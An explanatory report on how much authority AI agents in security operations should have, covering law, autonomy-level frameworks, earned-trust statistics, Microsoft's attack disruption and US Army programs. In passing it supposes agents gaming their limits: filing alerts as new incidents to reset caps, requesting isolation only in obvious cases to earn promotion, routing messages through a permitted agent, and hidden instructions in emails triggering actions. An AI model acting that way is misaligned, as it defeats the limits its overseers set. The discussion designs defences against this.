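Some steps remain with people. Under NIS2, members of the management body must approve the security measures and attend training. Under the SEC rules, the company must determine without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, which means roughly whether a sensible investor would care about it. Software may help with the analysis, but a person signs the filing. The deadlines also give companies a practical reason to keep people informed. If an agent finds a serious intrusion at 23:43 and nobody reads the finding until Monday, the company may have trouble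 arguing that it only became aware then.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general requirement of human oversight. Its Article 14 says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. This only requires that people be able to intervene, so an agent acting alone with a working stop button might well satisfy it. The Act requires people to confirm individual results in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two qualified people must then normally verify the match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required a human decision each time for high-risk systems in general, but they did not.

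Most defensive security tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but its recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, and some cases are borderline. An agent that also controls the safety of a pumping station could be high-risk, as could software that evaluates employees' behaviour at work to detect disloyalty. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

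European data protection law also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. This right probably doesn't cover locking an employee's account for an hour, but it almost certainly covers dismissing her because an agent identified her as the intruder.

The law is much stricter outside the company's own network, and whether a person makes the decision hardly matters there. Suppose the manufacturer's agent finds the address of the server that received the stolen drawings, along with a password that the attackers left in their program. US law and the laws of EU countries generally make it a crime to log in without authorisation, even to delete the drawings, and have no general exception for victims who strike back. The crisis director's approval wouldn't make it lawful, but she can call the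 police or ask the hosting company to act. The agent should not have the means to access outside systems in this way, because an approval button could lead a tired person to authorise an offence.

The law reserves a few acts to people, most of them acts of governance or disclosure, and makes organisations and their managers answer for nearly everything else, however it is done. It therefore gives the accountability argument little support. A good reply to that argument is that a person can answer for a standing rule as well as for a single click. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that his SOC releases a playbook only after at least two people have approved it. Those people are accountable for what the playbook does at three in the morning, much as a manager is accountable for the contract that lets an outside provider switch off a service. In some ways it is better to have people answer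 for a rule, because they can write it during the day, test it and ask the plant manager about it. The analyst who clicks at 23:52 has only a request and a few log lines on her screen, and she may approve the request without really checking.

The reply holds only to the extent that the person who signs the rule can foresee what it will do. A manager can foresee the effects of "Isolate any workstation that is encrypting files" but not those of "Contain the intrusion," which leaves the choice of steps to the agent. A manager who signs the second rule accepts blame for decisions the agent will make. Those who want people to make every consequential decision can fairly insist that nobody should delegate on such vague terms. A company could meet that objection by stating which machines an agent may isolate, how many, and for how long before a person must confirm. It could also name the manager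 who set those limits, so that the blame doesn't fall on whichever junior analyst was on duty.

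## The case for granting authority one kind of action at a time

Supporters of a second view of AI in incident response would set an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, because they think the right degree of autonomy depends on the action. Limits on which machines an agent may isolate, and how many, make sense only if isolating a workstation differs from disconnecting a server, and supporters of this view build on that difference. The same agent might search logs without asking anyone, isolate a few workstations on its own within fixed limits, and wait for a director's approval before it touches a server.

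### Four functions and ten levels

The idea predates language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) looked for an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Sheridan and a colleague had already drawn up a ten-level scale of automation for undersea robots in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

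Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, and allowed each function its own level of automation. In incident response, the first two produce a finding, the third covers both recommendation and decision, and the fourth is execution. A single system can then have a high level of automation for collecting logs and a low one for choosing what to do about them.

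To pick the levels, designers first consider how the automation affects the people who work with it, such as whether they lose track of the situation or lose their skills. They then consider how reliable it is and how much harm a wrong action would do. In the paper's main example, air traffic control, high levels were acceptable for gathering and analysing information, but in risky situations the computer was at most to recommend a decision. High levels have a drawback even where they are acceptable. Across 18 later experiments, the more of the job the automation had been doing, the worse people tended to cope when it failed.

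### Autonomy levels in the SOC

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) applies similar thinking to the SOC. It defines five levels of autonomy, modelled on the industry scale for self-driving cars, and gives most of them a range on a scale from 0 (a person does everything) to 1 (the agent does everything). At level 3, conditional autonomy, the agent acts alone within set limits and people handle whatever falls outside them. At level 4, independent autonomy, the agent acts alone and people review its actions afterwards.

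They also propose a formula for the right amount of autonomy, A:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is analysts' trust in the agent, all between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Complexity and risk lower autonomy, and trust raises it. Trust is a weighted average of how well the agent explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

With invented values of 0.5 for both weights and 0.7 for trust, isolating one workstation (complexity 0.2, risk 0.3) scores 0.93, which is level 4. Disconnecting the production-planning server (complexity 0.6, the maximum risk of 1) scores 0.76, which is level 3, so the agent could stop the factory without asking. If trust reaches 1, the agent has complete autonomy for every task, however dangerous. An agent could even gain authority over the server by explaining itself better, without becoming any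 less likely to be wrong.

The trust thresholds are vaguer than the formula. An agent needs "high" trust to block an internet address known to be malicious, "medium" trust to sort phishing emails with human review, and "low" trust to investigate an attack on a previously unknown weakness, because a person does most of that work. A SOC can't tell from these labels when an agent is ready for the next level.

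Mohsin and colleagues tried out part of the scheme on a cyber range, a simulated network for exercises. The range imitated a port, where attackers tried to falsify depth readings in the shipping channel, tamper with a conveyor belt and disrupt a driverless train. CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI model, worked with the defenders. It started at level 1, operated mainly at level 2, where it needed approval for major actions, and reached level 3 for low-risk tasks. One passage of the paper goes further and mentions "full autonomy" under specific rules.

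The paper reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations shrank from three hours to one, and the average response time dropped from eight hours to 90 minutes. But it describes no control group and doesn't explain where the earlier figures come from, so some of the improvement may have come from analysts getting more practice. Analysts also had to reverse some unintended blocks, but the paper doesn't give the number, which would have been the most useful figure for judging whether level 3 was safe. At best, the exercises show that analysts will work with an agent whose authority grows over time. The formula and the thresholds are still proposals, since the paper doesn't report anyone using them to set CyberAlly's level.

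### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, an August 2026 guide for security leaders, is a table in which a company writes down what its agents may do, with one row for each workflow where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. Organisations often lack such a record. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 39% of organisations said their use of generative AI for security was informal, with no policy.

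The matrix has five levels of autonomy, close to those of the SOC framework.

| Level | Who acts, and who checks | Range in Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | A person does all the work | About 0 |
| 1, advisory | AI recommends and drafts, and a person performs every action | 0.2–0.4 |
| 2, supervised | The agent acts after a person approves each action | 0.4–0.6 |
| 3, conditional | The agent acts alone within limits, and a person handles exceptions | 0.7–0.8 |
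| 4, independent | The agent acts alone, and a person audits afterwards | 0.9–1.0 |

The biggest step in authority is from level 2 to level 3, where the agent first acts without anyone approving the particular action. Neither scale has an equivalent of level 6 of the older scale, in which the computer announces an action and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. That would work well for isolating a workstation.

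Zeltser's main addition is to sort actions into five classes, each with its own level.

| Class | What the agent does | Why it needs its own level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searches logs, tickets or mailboxes | A wrong search changes nothing but can expose sensitive data |
| Write | Changes something it can change back itself, such as isolating a workstation or disabling an account | People can recover from a mistake, at a price, once they notice it |
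| Send | Writes to anyone outside the team | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Commits money, credits or computing quota | An agent can use up a budget before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removes something that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back | The loss may be permanent |

An action counts as a write only if the agent can undo every change in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a backup. Isolating a workstation qualifies because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process, or forcing a running program to stop, doesn't qualify because restarting the program won't restore what it held in memory. That memory may be the only evidence of how the attacker got in. On some machines hit by the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, it also contained what was needed to decrypt the files.

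Different deletions can warrant different levels of autonomy. An agent that restarts stuck web servers can safely kill processes on its own, since nobody needs the contents of their memory, but Zeltser advises a low level when the process may belong to an attacker. Quarantining a file also counts as a deletion under this definition, because restoring the file requires the saved copy, and antivirus software has quarantined files at level 4 for decades.

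Ransomware can destroy files while an agent at the low level waits for approval. Isolating a machine stops the ransomware from spreading but not from encrypting that machine's disk. If the purchasing workstation keeps losing 150 files a minute, the rate in the invented case, a five-minute wait for approval to kill the program means losing 750 files. Some endpoint tools can pause a program instead, which stops the encryption and preserves the program's memory. The agent can resume the program if it was harmless, so the action counts as a write. Making an action reversible is often a less risky way to gain speed than trusting the agent more.

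### The gate, the accountable person and the expiry date

Actions of the same class can differ widely in how many people a mistake would affect. Disabling the administrator account and disconnecting the production-planning server are both writes, but so is isolating one laptop. A separate column therefore records the gate, the point at which a person approves an action, overrides it while it is under way or reverses it afterwards. Whether an action needs approval in advance depends on its blast radius, or how much of the organisation it could harm if it is wrong, and its reversibility, or whether someone can undo it before the damage spreads.

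Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on how soon someone notices the mistake, as well as on the technology. Reconnecting the manufacturer's server may take a minute, and the plant can work from printed orders for about four hours. A wrong disconnection does little harm if someone notices it by 01:00. If nobody notices until morning, the lines will have stopped, so the command is practically irreversible unless an alert engineer is on call.

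Another column lists the person who is accountable for the agent's actions and who alone may raise its authority. The next lists the harm that could still occur and the safeguard that limits it. A safeguard doesn't change an action's class, because it can fail. Purging emails is classed as deletion even if they are supposed to be backed up, since the backup may have been switched off without anyone noticing.

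The last column lists the events that reopen the decision and the row's expiry date. On that date, every grant above level 2 drops to level 2, where even searches need approval, until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. Zeltser intends this nuisance to force a prompt decision, but it could be dangerous if the date fell during an attack. If the manufacturer's row had expired at midnight on that Friday, the only analyst on duty would have had to approve each log search while workstations were being encrypted. A sensible company would add a rule that no row expires during a declared incident.

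### Promotion to five workstations

One sample row in the matrix, with illustrative values, covers endpoint isolation. The agent may read at level 4, but it isolates machines at level 2, so an analyst approves each isolation. Isolating a server or more than five workstations requires approval from the incident response lead. The SOC manager is accountable during the day, and the on-call lead is accountable after hours. Every isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine within minutes.

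If the agent's isolations are accurate for a quarter, it can be promoted to level 3. It may then isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, provided the detection is high-confidence. If it makes two false isolations in a quarter, it should stay at level 2 or return there. Hospitals train doctors similarly, having residents perform procedures under supervision before they do so alone.

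In the hypothetical Friday night attack, a promoted agent would isolate the first workstation at 23:40 and the next four as they appeared. It would then have to ask for approval before isolating the sixth, even though that machine is just as infected. The limit is meant for cases where the detection is wrong and hundreds of healthy machines look infected, as happened with McAfee's update in 2010. It would have confined that kind of failure to five machines, but in a real attack it would briefly delay isolating the sixth.

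The limit's weakness is that it applies per incident, so an agent that files every alert as a new incident never reaches it. Counting isolations per hour across the whole company would be safer, because the agent couldn't reset that count by opening a new incident.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks to isolate ten workstations a month, and all 30 requests in its first quarter prove correct. Under the sample row, this record would qualify the agent for promotion, but 30 successes are weaker evidence of a low error rate than they seem.

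If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent isolations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. They recommended it for more than 30 cases, but it is still a close approximation at exactly 30.

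Thirty isolations without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 10%, and 300 with a rate of about 1%. At ten isolations a month, an agent would need two and a half years to reach 300. An agent that is wrong one time in twenty would still have about a 21% chance of making no errors in its first quarter, or 30 isolations.

The demotion rule has a related fault, because it depends on the number of mistakes regardless of how many isolations the agent performs. With 30 isolations a quarter, an agent with a 5% error rate has about a 45% chance of making the two mistakes that would demote it. With 300 isolations, an agent with a 1% error rate has an 80% chance. The trigger should be an error rate, since a fixed count would demote good agents in busy SOCs more often than mediocre agents in quiet ones.

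The 3/n rule also assumes that the events are independent and have a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Six workstations attacked through one stolen account are closer to one trial than to six. If the 30 isolations came from only five attacks, the number of independent trials might be nearer five, and five trials without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as about 45%.

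Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. At level 2, an analyst can refuse a bad request to isolate a workstation. If the company counts only false isolations, the agent gets credit for the analyst's care, so refused requests must count as errors too. The record also omits attacks for which the agent never requested isolation, so an agent could earn promotion by asking only in obvious cases.

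Some statisticians consider the 95% bound too pessimistic to base decisions on. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that conservative bounds can backfire in later calculations and that analysts should use all the information they have, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". If the vendor had recorded two mistakes in 200 comparable isolations at other companies, the manufacturer could pool them with its own 30 and estimate an error rate of 0.9%. How comparable those companies are is a matter of judgement, and the vendor has a stake in that judgement.

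*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds, and that mixing methods makes comparisons incoherent. A company that compares the agent's worst plausible error rate with its analysts' average would unfairly favour the analysts. It should use the same measure for both, so it also has to record how often the analysts isolate the wrong machine.

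For workstations, 30 isolations without a mistake may be enough, even if the true error rate is as high as 10%. At ten isolations a month, that rate means about one employee a month loses a connection until the help desk restores it. The same 30 isolations are almost no evidence about servers, which run different software and produce different alerts, and where one mistake could lose a shift's work. The limit of five workstations contributes more to safety than the quarter without mistakes does, because it works even if the error rate is far higher than the company believes.

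### Updates, accumulation and tools that can't enforce the limits

The most damaging objection to earned autonomy is that a vendor can replace an agent's underlying model several times a year, and the new model may behave differently on the same alerts. The probability of error is then no longer constant, so strictly speaking n returns to zero. At ten isolations a month, the manufacturer's agent would need 30 months to collect 300, so it would never do so on one version. Mohsin and colleagues list retraining and gradual decline in a model's performance among the unsolved problems of their framework.

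In the matrix, a significant change of model reopens the decision. This rule is right, but following it literally could keep an agent on probation permanently. The company can shorten the probation by replaying old alerts through the new version, as Tsegai and colleagues did in their tests, and comparing its requests with what turned out to be true. It can also run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks, recording what it would have isolated without letting it act. Neither method fully replaces experience, because the alerts don't change in response to the new version's decisions. Still, they can supply hundreds of cases within days, and the cap on workstations stays in force whichever model is running.

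Another objection is that actions that are easy to reverse individually can be hard to reverse in bulk. If the agent isolates five workstations in each of twenty incidents, it disconnects 100 of the manufacturer's 800, and a help desk that can release one in minutes may need all Saturday to release 100. One action can also prevent another from being undone. If the agent disables the administrator account and isolates the only workstation from which someone could restore it, the company is locked out, even though either action alone could have been reversed.

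When one command does several things, such as changing a system and notifying a supplier, the matrix applies the lowest of the relevant levels, but it doesn't cover a series of separate commands. The company therefore also needs to limit the running total of the agent's actions. It could allow at most ten isolated workstations at any moment, no more than three in one department, and no action against accounts or machines on which recovery depends. Once the agent reaches a limit, it has to ask for approval, however harmless the next step looks.

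Enforcement is harder. Zeltser concedes that few of the products agents connect to can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run freely. Microsoft's Outlook separates permission to send mail from permission to read and change it, but Gmail's broader permissions bundle sending with reading. An endpoint console may let an account isolate any machine or none, with no way to limit it to five workstations and no servers. If one agent works in several workflows under a single identity, it in effect has the most permissive workflow's authority in all of them, so each workflow needs its own identity. An agent that may not send messages must not get around the ban by passing its draft to an agent that may.

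A company can work around some of this by placing its own software between the agent and the console. That software holds the credential, counts the isolations, checks each machine against a list of servers, and forwards only requests within the limits. Building it takes engineering time that a small company may not have, and someone must keep the list of servers up to date. The written limits and the actual permissions will also stop matching unless someone regularly compares them.

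If neither the tools nor a manual check can enforce a grant, Zeltser says to lower it to a level the company can enforce. At a manufacturer whose console grants either full access or none, and which has nobody to build software between the console and the agent, the analyst would go on approving every isolation, however good the agent's record. Where an agent reads emails or other text that an attacker may have written, the matrix also keeps costly actions at level 2 or tightens their limits, because instructions hidden in that text could trigger any action the agent is allowed to take alone.

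## The case for letting agents contain attacks without approval

Supporters of a third view want an agent to contain an attack as soon as it finds one, without waiting for approval, which they think often comes too late to matter. Some favour conditional autonomy (level 3 in Zeltser's matrix), and others would accept independent autonomy (level 4). The dispute is about containment, and hardly any supporters want an agent to pay a ransom or write to customers.

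The best-known argument for containment without approval is that some attacks spread within minutes, while the fictional manufacturer's crisis cell needs 40 minutes to assemble. Larger attacks also make approval slower. If an analyst takes two minutes to check each request and 60 workstations start encrypting at once, the last one waits two hours, whereas software can isolate 60 machines almost as quickly as one. On some networks nobody is on duty, so requiring approval effectively prevents the agent from acting.

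*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Russia launched it against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it within hours and published the means to recognise it, yet it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. Detection helped only the defenders who acted on it in time. The example is imperfect, because slow approval was probably not the cause after a month. Many victims may not have installed the protection, and they wouldn't have had an agent either.

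### From military research to authorisation thresholds

Armed forces took up the idea early because they can't count on having an expert nearby. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which computers hacked one another and defended themselves without human help, mostly using techniques that people had prescribed. A NATO research group then proposed agents that would hide on military networks, watch for enemy malware and destroy it. They would work mostly alone because "human cyber experts will always be scarce on the battlefield". The same argument applies to a small company with no night shift, even if attacks are slow, although that company could hire an outside provider.

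Lohn and colleagues, writing for the research centres CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute and CSET at Georgetown University, interviewed 23 experts, reviewed the literature and ran some of the available agents. They focused on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. The simulations were tiny. One leading competition had 13 computers and 158 possible defensive actions, and the winning agent considered only 36 of those actions. Rewards were also hard to define, since an agent with an incomplete goal may achieve it by turning every system off.

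They found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use, though they counted only agents that could take many kinds of action across a network, including high-impact ones. They also recognised that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step. They therefore asked policymakers for authorisation thresholds that state how capable and trustworthy an agent must be before it may take a decision of a given risk. The thresholds might change with the threat, like DEFCON, the US military's alert scale. Whatever the threshold, an agent would have to log its decisions and its reasons, and operators would have to be able to redirect or stop it.

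The same researchers named situations where speed matters less. Copying large files takes time, and some attackers work slowly to avoid detection. Defenders can sometimes slow the network down until people catch up. The case for acting without approval is therefore much stronger against ransomware than against a spy who has been reading email for months.

Three years later, the technology has changed more than the rules. Developers now build most new agents on language models, which don't need a simulated network to learn from. But *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) still describes fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. The US Army began working on its own scale of acceptable risk only in 2026. Commercial products have made more progress by taking on less ambitious tasks.

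### Automatic attack disruption

Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security products, in late 2022. Defender gathers alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications, and combines those that seem to belong to the same attack into one incident. The feature acts when the combined evidence gives high confidence that an attacker controls particular machines or accounts, so a single odd login wouldn't normally trigger it.

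Defender can contain an attack without approval in a few ways. It can make other protected computers refuse a device's connections, disable an account in the directory, or block an account's remote access to protected computers. None of these actions deletes anything, and an analyst can reverse them from the Defender console. Security teams can also exclude accounts and devices in advance.

Microsoft describes the signals behind these actions as high-confidence, but it is assessing a product it sells. Customers need to know how many of the accounts the feature disabled belonged to people who were just doing their jobs. A company can count these accounts on its own network, but it may see too few containments in a year to learn much from them.

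Automatic attack disruption shows that companies will accept containment without approval when the actions are few and reversible. It is weaker evidence that they will accept it from AI agents, because the feature is closer to a sophisticated playbook than to an agent that plans its own investigation. That difference matters to anyone who has to predict the system's next action.

Exclusions can also protect the attacker. The invented manufacturer has reason to exclude its administrator account, since several factory systems depend on it and a false containment could stop production. But the attacker seems to be using that same account. A narrower action might avoid this trade-off. If the agent blocked only connections from the purchasing department to the production-planning server, the attacker would lose that route while the assembly lines kept receiving their instructions. Finer controls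 like this probably strengthen the case for autonomy more than a few extra points of accuracy would, because they make mistakes less disruptive.

### The US Army's exercise

The US Army has argued for machine-speed defence more publicly than most organisations, and has described in some detail what it lets its agents do. On 27 April 2026 it invited 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. According to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the scenario was a future Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary used AI to launch continuous attacks that adapted faster than people could respond. The executives had to suggest existing products that could help.

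Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told reporters after the exercise that AI's role could not be limited to augmenting people. "If it is, then we're going to be more behind than we believe," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the exercise was a seminar in which executives made suggestions and officers asked questions, with no detailed simulation of the fighting. It didn't test Eubank's view, and because the scenario assumed that attackers would outpace human defenders, the discussion isn't evidence that they would.

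The exercise led Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, to ask whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more tolerance for risk during a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank concluded that his command needed a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents. This is close to the thresholds that Lohn and colleagues requested in 2023, including the comparison with alert levels.

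Loosening the limits in wartime makes sense if delay does more damage then. However, war is also when an agent is most likely to meet attacks unlike those it has handled before, and when an enemy has the most to gain from provoking it into cutting off healthy systems. An army that plans to give agents more freedom in a crisis would have to test them under crisis conditions first.

### Task Force Lexington

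Army Cyber Command had also set up Task Force Lexington that April to build and train agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that the task force has eight to ten staff. The command's agents on the Department of Defense's network included 17 "agentic mission elements", which search for intruders daily. The task force had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their price per token.

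Each agent has a job that a soldier or civilian could have, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers). In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank says that an agent must qualify for its job, then goes on a mission while a person watches, and returns to training when it makes a mistake. By October, the command had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents.

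Treating agents as recruits gives the Army a familiar way to extend trust. But unlike a hundred soldiers who pass the same course, a hundred copies of one agent may all misread the same harmless event in the same way at the same moment. Even after an agent qualifies, the Army therefore has to limit how much all its copies together may do.

A governance board in Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised, according to Ceder, a reporter at *Military Times*. The Army therefore grants authority task by task, as supporters of conditional limits for each action recommend. Ceder also quotes a commander, Eubank, who claims that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That estimate is about analytical work and doesn't show how well an agent would choose what to disconnect.

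Other Army tools also leave the choice to people. NimbusAI is software for searching the Army's security data. It finds the threat and the soldier decides how to intercept it, an officer on the project explains in *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026).

### Project Griffin and what the Army has allowed so far

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to move from detection to response. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions to Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* traces it to the April exercise, after which Pugh's office listed about 20 possible capabilities and chose three. In August, Pugh said Griffin's agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously".

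DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes a system the Army asked companies to build, which would read data from the Army's network sensors and act through existing security tools, including Microsoft Defender. Its commands would cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching software flaws. Administrators would set how confident an agent must be before taking each level of response. The Army also asked for an undo function, a record of every action, and a "master kill switch" that could stop pending higher-level actions within seconds.

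The kill switch can stop an action that is still waiting, but an agent can isolate a machine in half a second, before anyone can use the switch. For fast actions, safety depends on being able to undo them. A temporary firewall block is easy to undo, but a patch that crashes an old system may not be, so the seven functions shouldn't all have the same threshold.

Griffin's solicitation stayed open for a week and drew 108 submissions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The Army narrowed the field to ten companies, then two. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* names the winners as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million. That is a small contract for a network the size of the Army's, and it pays to develop a capability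 the Army doesn't yet have.

To justify autonomous response, a system would need a low false alarm rate as well as good detection. Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring platform, had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity as a prototype, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025), and Pugh put it at roughly 90% in October 2026. These are the Army's own figures, and they don't include the false alarm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 100,000 logins a day, ten of them malicious. A system that catches 87% of the malicious ones finds about nine. If it also wrongly flags one harmless login in a thousand, it adds about 100 false alarms. An agent that disabled every flagged account would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Reducing that to about one in ten would require wrongly flagging only one harmless login in 100,000.

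Eubank described the agents' authority most clearly at an Army conference on 12 October, days before the expected Griffin awards. "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," he said, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. In August he had said that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". He had also spoken of people being "in and on the loop". A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Some of the agents' searches may therefore run without approval each time, but the Army hasn't described any agent that contains attacks on its own.

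The Army permits agents to do much less than it wants from them. Its generals say that adversaries attack at machine speed while the Army defends at human speed, but they had not let an agent take a risky action by itself. Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed, so the restriction isn't evidence that the agents perform badly. He also said the harder question might be whether people were ready to let an agent act. But an organisation that approves every consequential action can't yet show that autonomous containment is safe, and other organisations shouldn't cite the Army as if it had.

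### Limits that the agent cannot argue away

Yazdinejad and colleagues accept that people will sometimes be too slow to approve an action. In electricity grids, they think a system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. They call the difference between the speed of such actions and the speed of human oversight the "governance latency gap". To replace that approval, they propose four principles that move the human decision to the design stage.

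The first is bounded autonomy, in which an operator declares an "autonomy envelope" that lists the actions an agent may take alone, the equipment it must never touch, how long it may act before a person renews its authority, and what it does if its sensors fail. On a grid, the agent might be allowed to isolate part of the computer network but not to change the settings of the relays that protect power lines, and it would need a person's authorisation to operate physical switches. The envelope therefore rules out some of the most drastic actions people associate with defending a substation in milliseconds.

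Escalation thresholds, the second principle, specify when the agent must stop and involve a person:

Escalate if t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here t is time, externality is the effect on other organisations, and T and the three τ values are limits that the operator sets. The word "or" matters most because it means that nothing can compensate for breaching a limit. In the formula by Mohsin and colleagues, enough trust could outweigh any risk, even that of stopping a factory. With an invented confidence limit of 90%, the manufacturer's agent could isolate a workstation if it were 97% sure of an attack, but would have to ask about the 23:52 login if it were only 60% sure. Even at 99%, it would have to ask before disconnecting the server, because the risk to production would exceed the risk limit.

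How well the rule works depends on the numbers in it, but Yazdinejad and colleagues give no values and report no trial. Someone also has to check that an agent reporting 97% confidence is right about 97 times in 100. The paper lists deception, such as luring attackers to a fake server, both as an action an agent might take automatically and as a trigger for asking a person. Each operator would have to decide before an attack whether deception needs approval.

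Escalation also brings back the delay that autonomy was supposed to remove. Yazdinejad and colleagues address this by letting the agent switch to a safe mode with less authority instead of just waiting. At the manufacturer, safe mode could mean keeping the six workstations isolated and blocking the purchasing department's route to the server while the crisis cell assembles. The company would have to choose that mode beforehand and make sure it didn't interrupt production.

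The third principle is that outsiders must be able to audit the agent's decisions. Its logs should connect each event to the data, the assessment and the action that followed, and record which version of the model was running. The fourth is coordination with neighbouring operators, because isolating part of one grid can disturb another across a border. Operators would agree in advance which automatic actions they accept and how to notify each other. A manufacturer has a smaller version of this problem when its agent cuts a connection that a supplier depends on.

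Most serious advocates accept such limits. Lohn and colleagues did not envisage agents acting outside the defended network, where the law becomes much stricter. Microsoft offers exclusions and a way to undo containment, and the Army asked for confidence thresholds and a kill switch. These advocates disagree with supporters of task-by-task authority mainly about where to start. An advocate of autonomy would switch on containment within the limits now and restrict it if it went wrong, while a more cautious company would wait until the agent had earned that authority.

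### Who gains from more autonomy

Many of those urging faster adoption also sell the products. Amazon Web Services took part in the April exercise and later won part of the Griffin pilot. The other participants that Axios named included Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Darktrace, which sell security software, AI models or both. The Army had asked participants which existing industry tools could help, so they were unlikely to say it needed fewer.

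Wraithwatch (2026), a company that announced a $30 million contract to supply several US federal agencies, uses the boldest language. Its founder called for "hyper-autonomy for defense" to counter hyper-autonomy in attackers. Its press release describes the platform in one place as deploying defences at machine speed and in another as producing plans for repairing weaknesses. A platform that only produces plans could leave every decision to people. The release doesn't specify which actions the agencies let the software take without approval, so the contract shows that the government is buying such systems but not how much authority it has given them.

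Researchers and officials have interests too, though usually less direct ones. Lohn and colleagues recommended more funding for their field, and Army leaders were arguing for faster purchasing. These interests don't disprove the argument about speed, but they are a reason why buyers should ask vendors how many containments were false, how long those took to reverse and how many attacks the system missed, preferably with figures from customers who have no stake in the sale.

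## When waiting for approval costs more than a wrong action

Acting without approval is worth the risk only if attackers do serious harm in the time a person takes to answer. The best-known figures on how fast attackers move come from Mandiant (Google's incident-response business), CrowdStrike (which makes endpoint protection) and Palo Alto Networks (whose response team is called Unit 42). All three sell faster response to defenders, so what they measured, and in which cases, is worth checking.

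### How fast intruders move

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) and Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) all give figures for 2025, but they measure the duration of different parts of an attack.

| Stretch of the attack | Source | Typical value | Fast cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one group's first access to a second group's access | Mandiant | Median 22 seconds | – |
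| From the first machine to another machine | CrowdStrike | Average 29 minutes | Record 27 seconds |
| From first access to data theft | Palo Alto Networks | Median two days | Fastest quarter within 72 minutes |
| From first access to discovery | Mandiant | Median 14 days | – |

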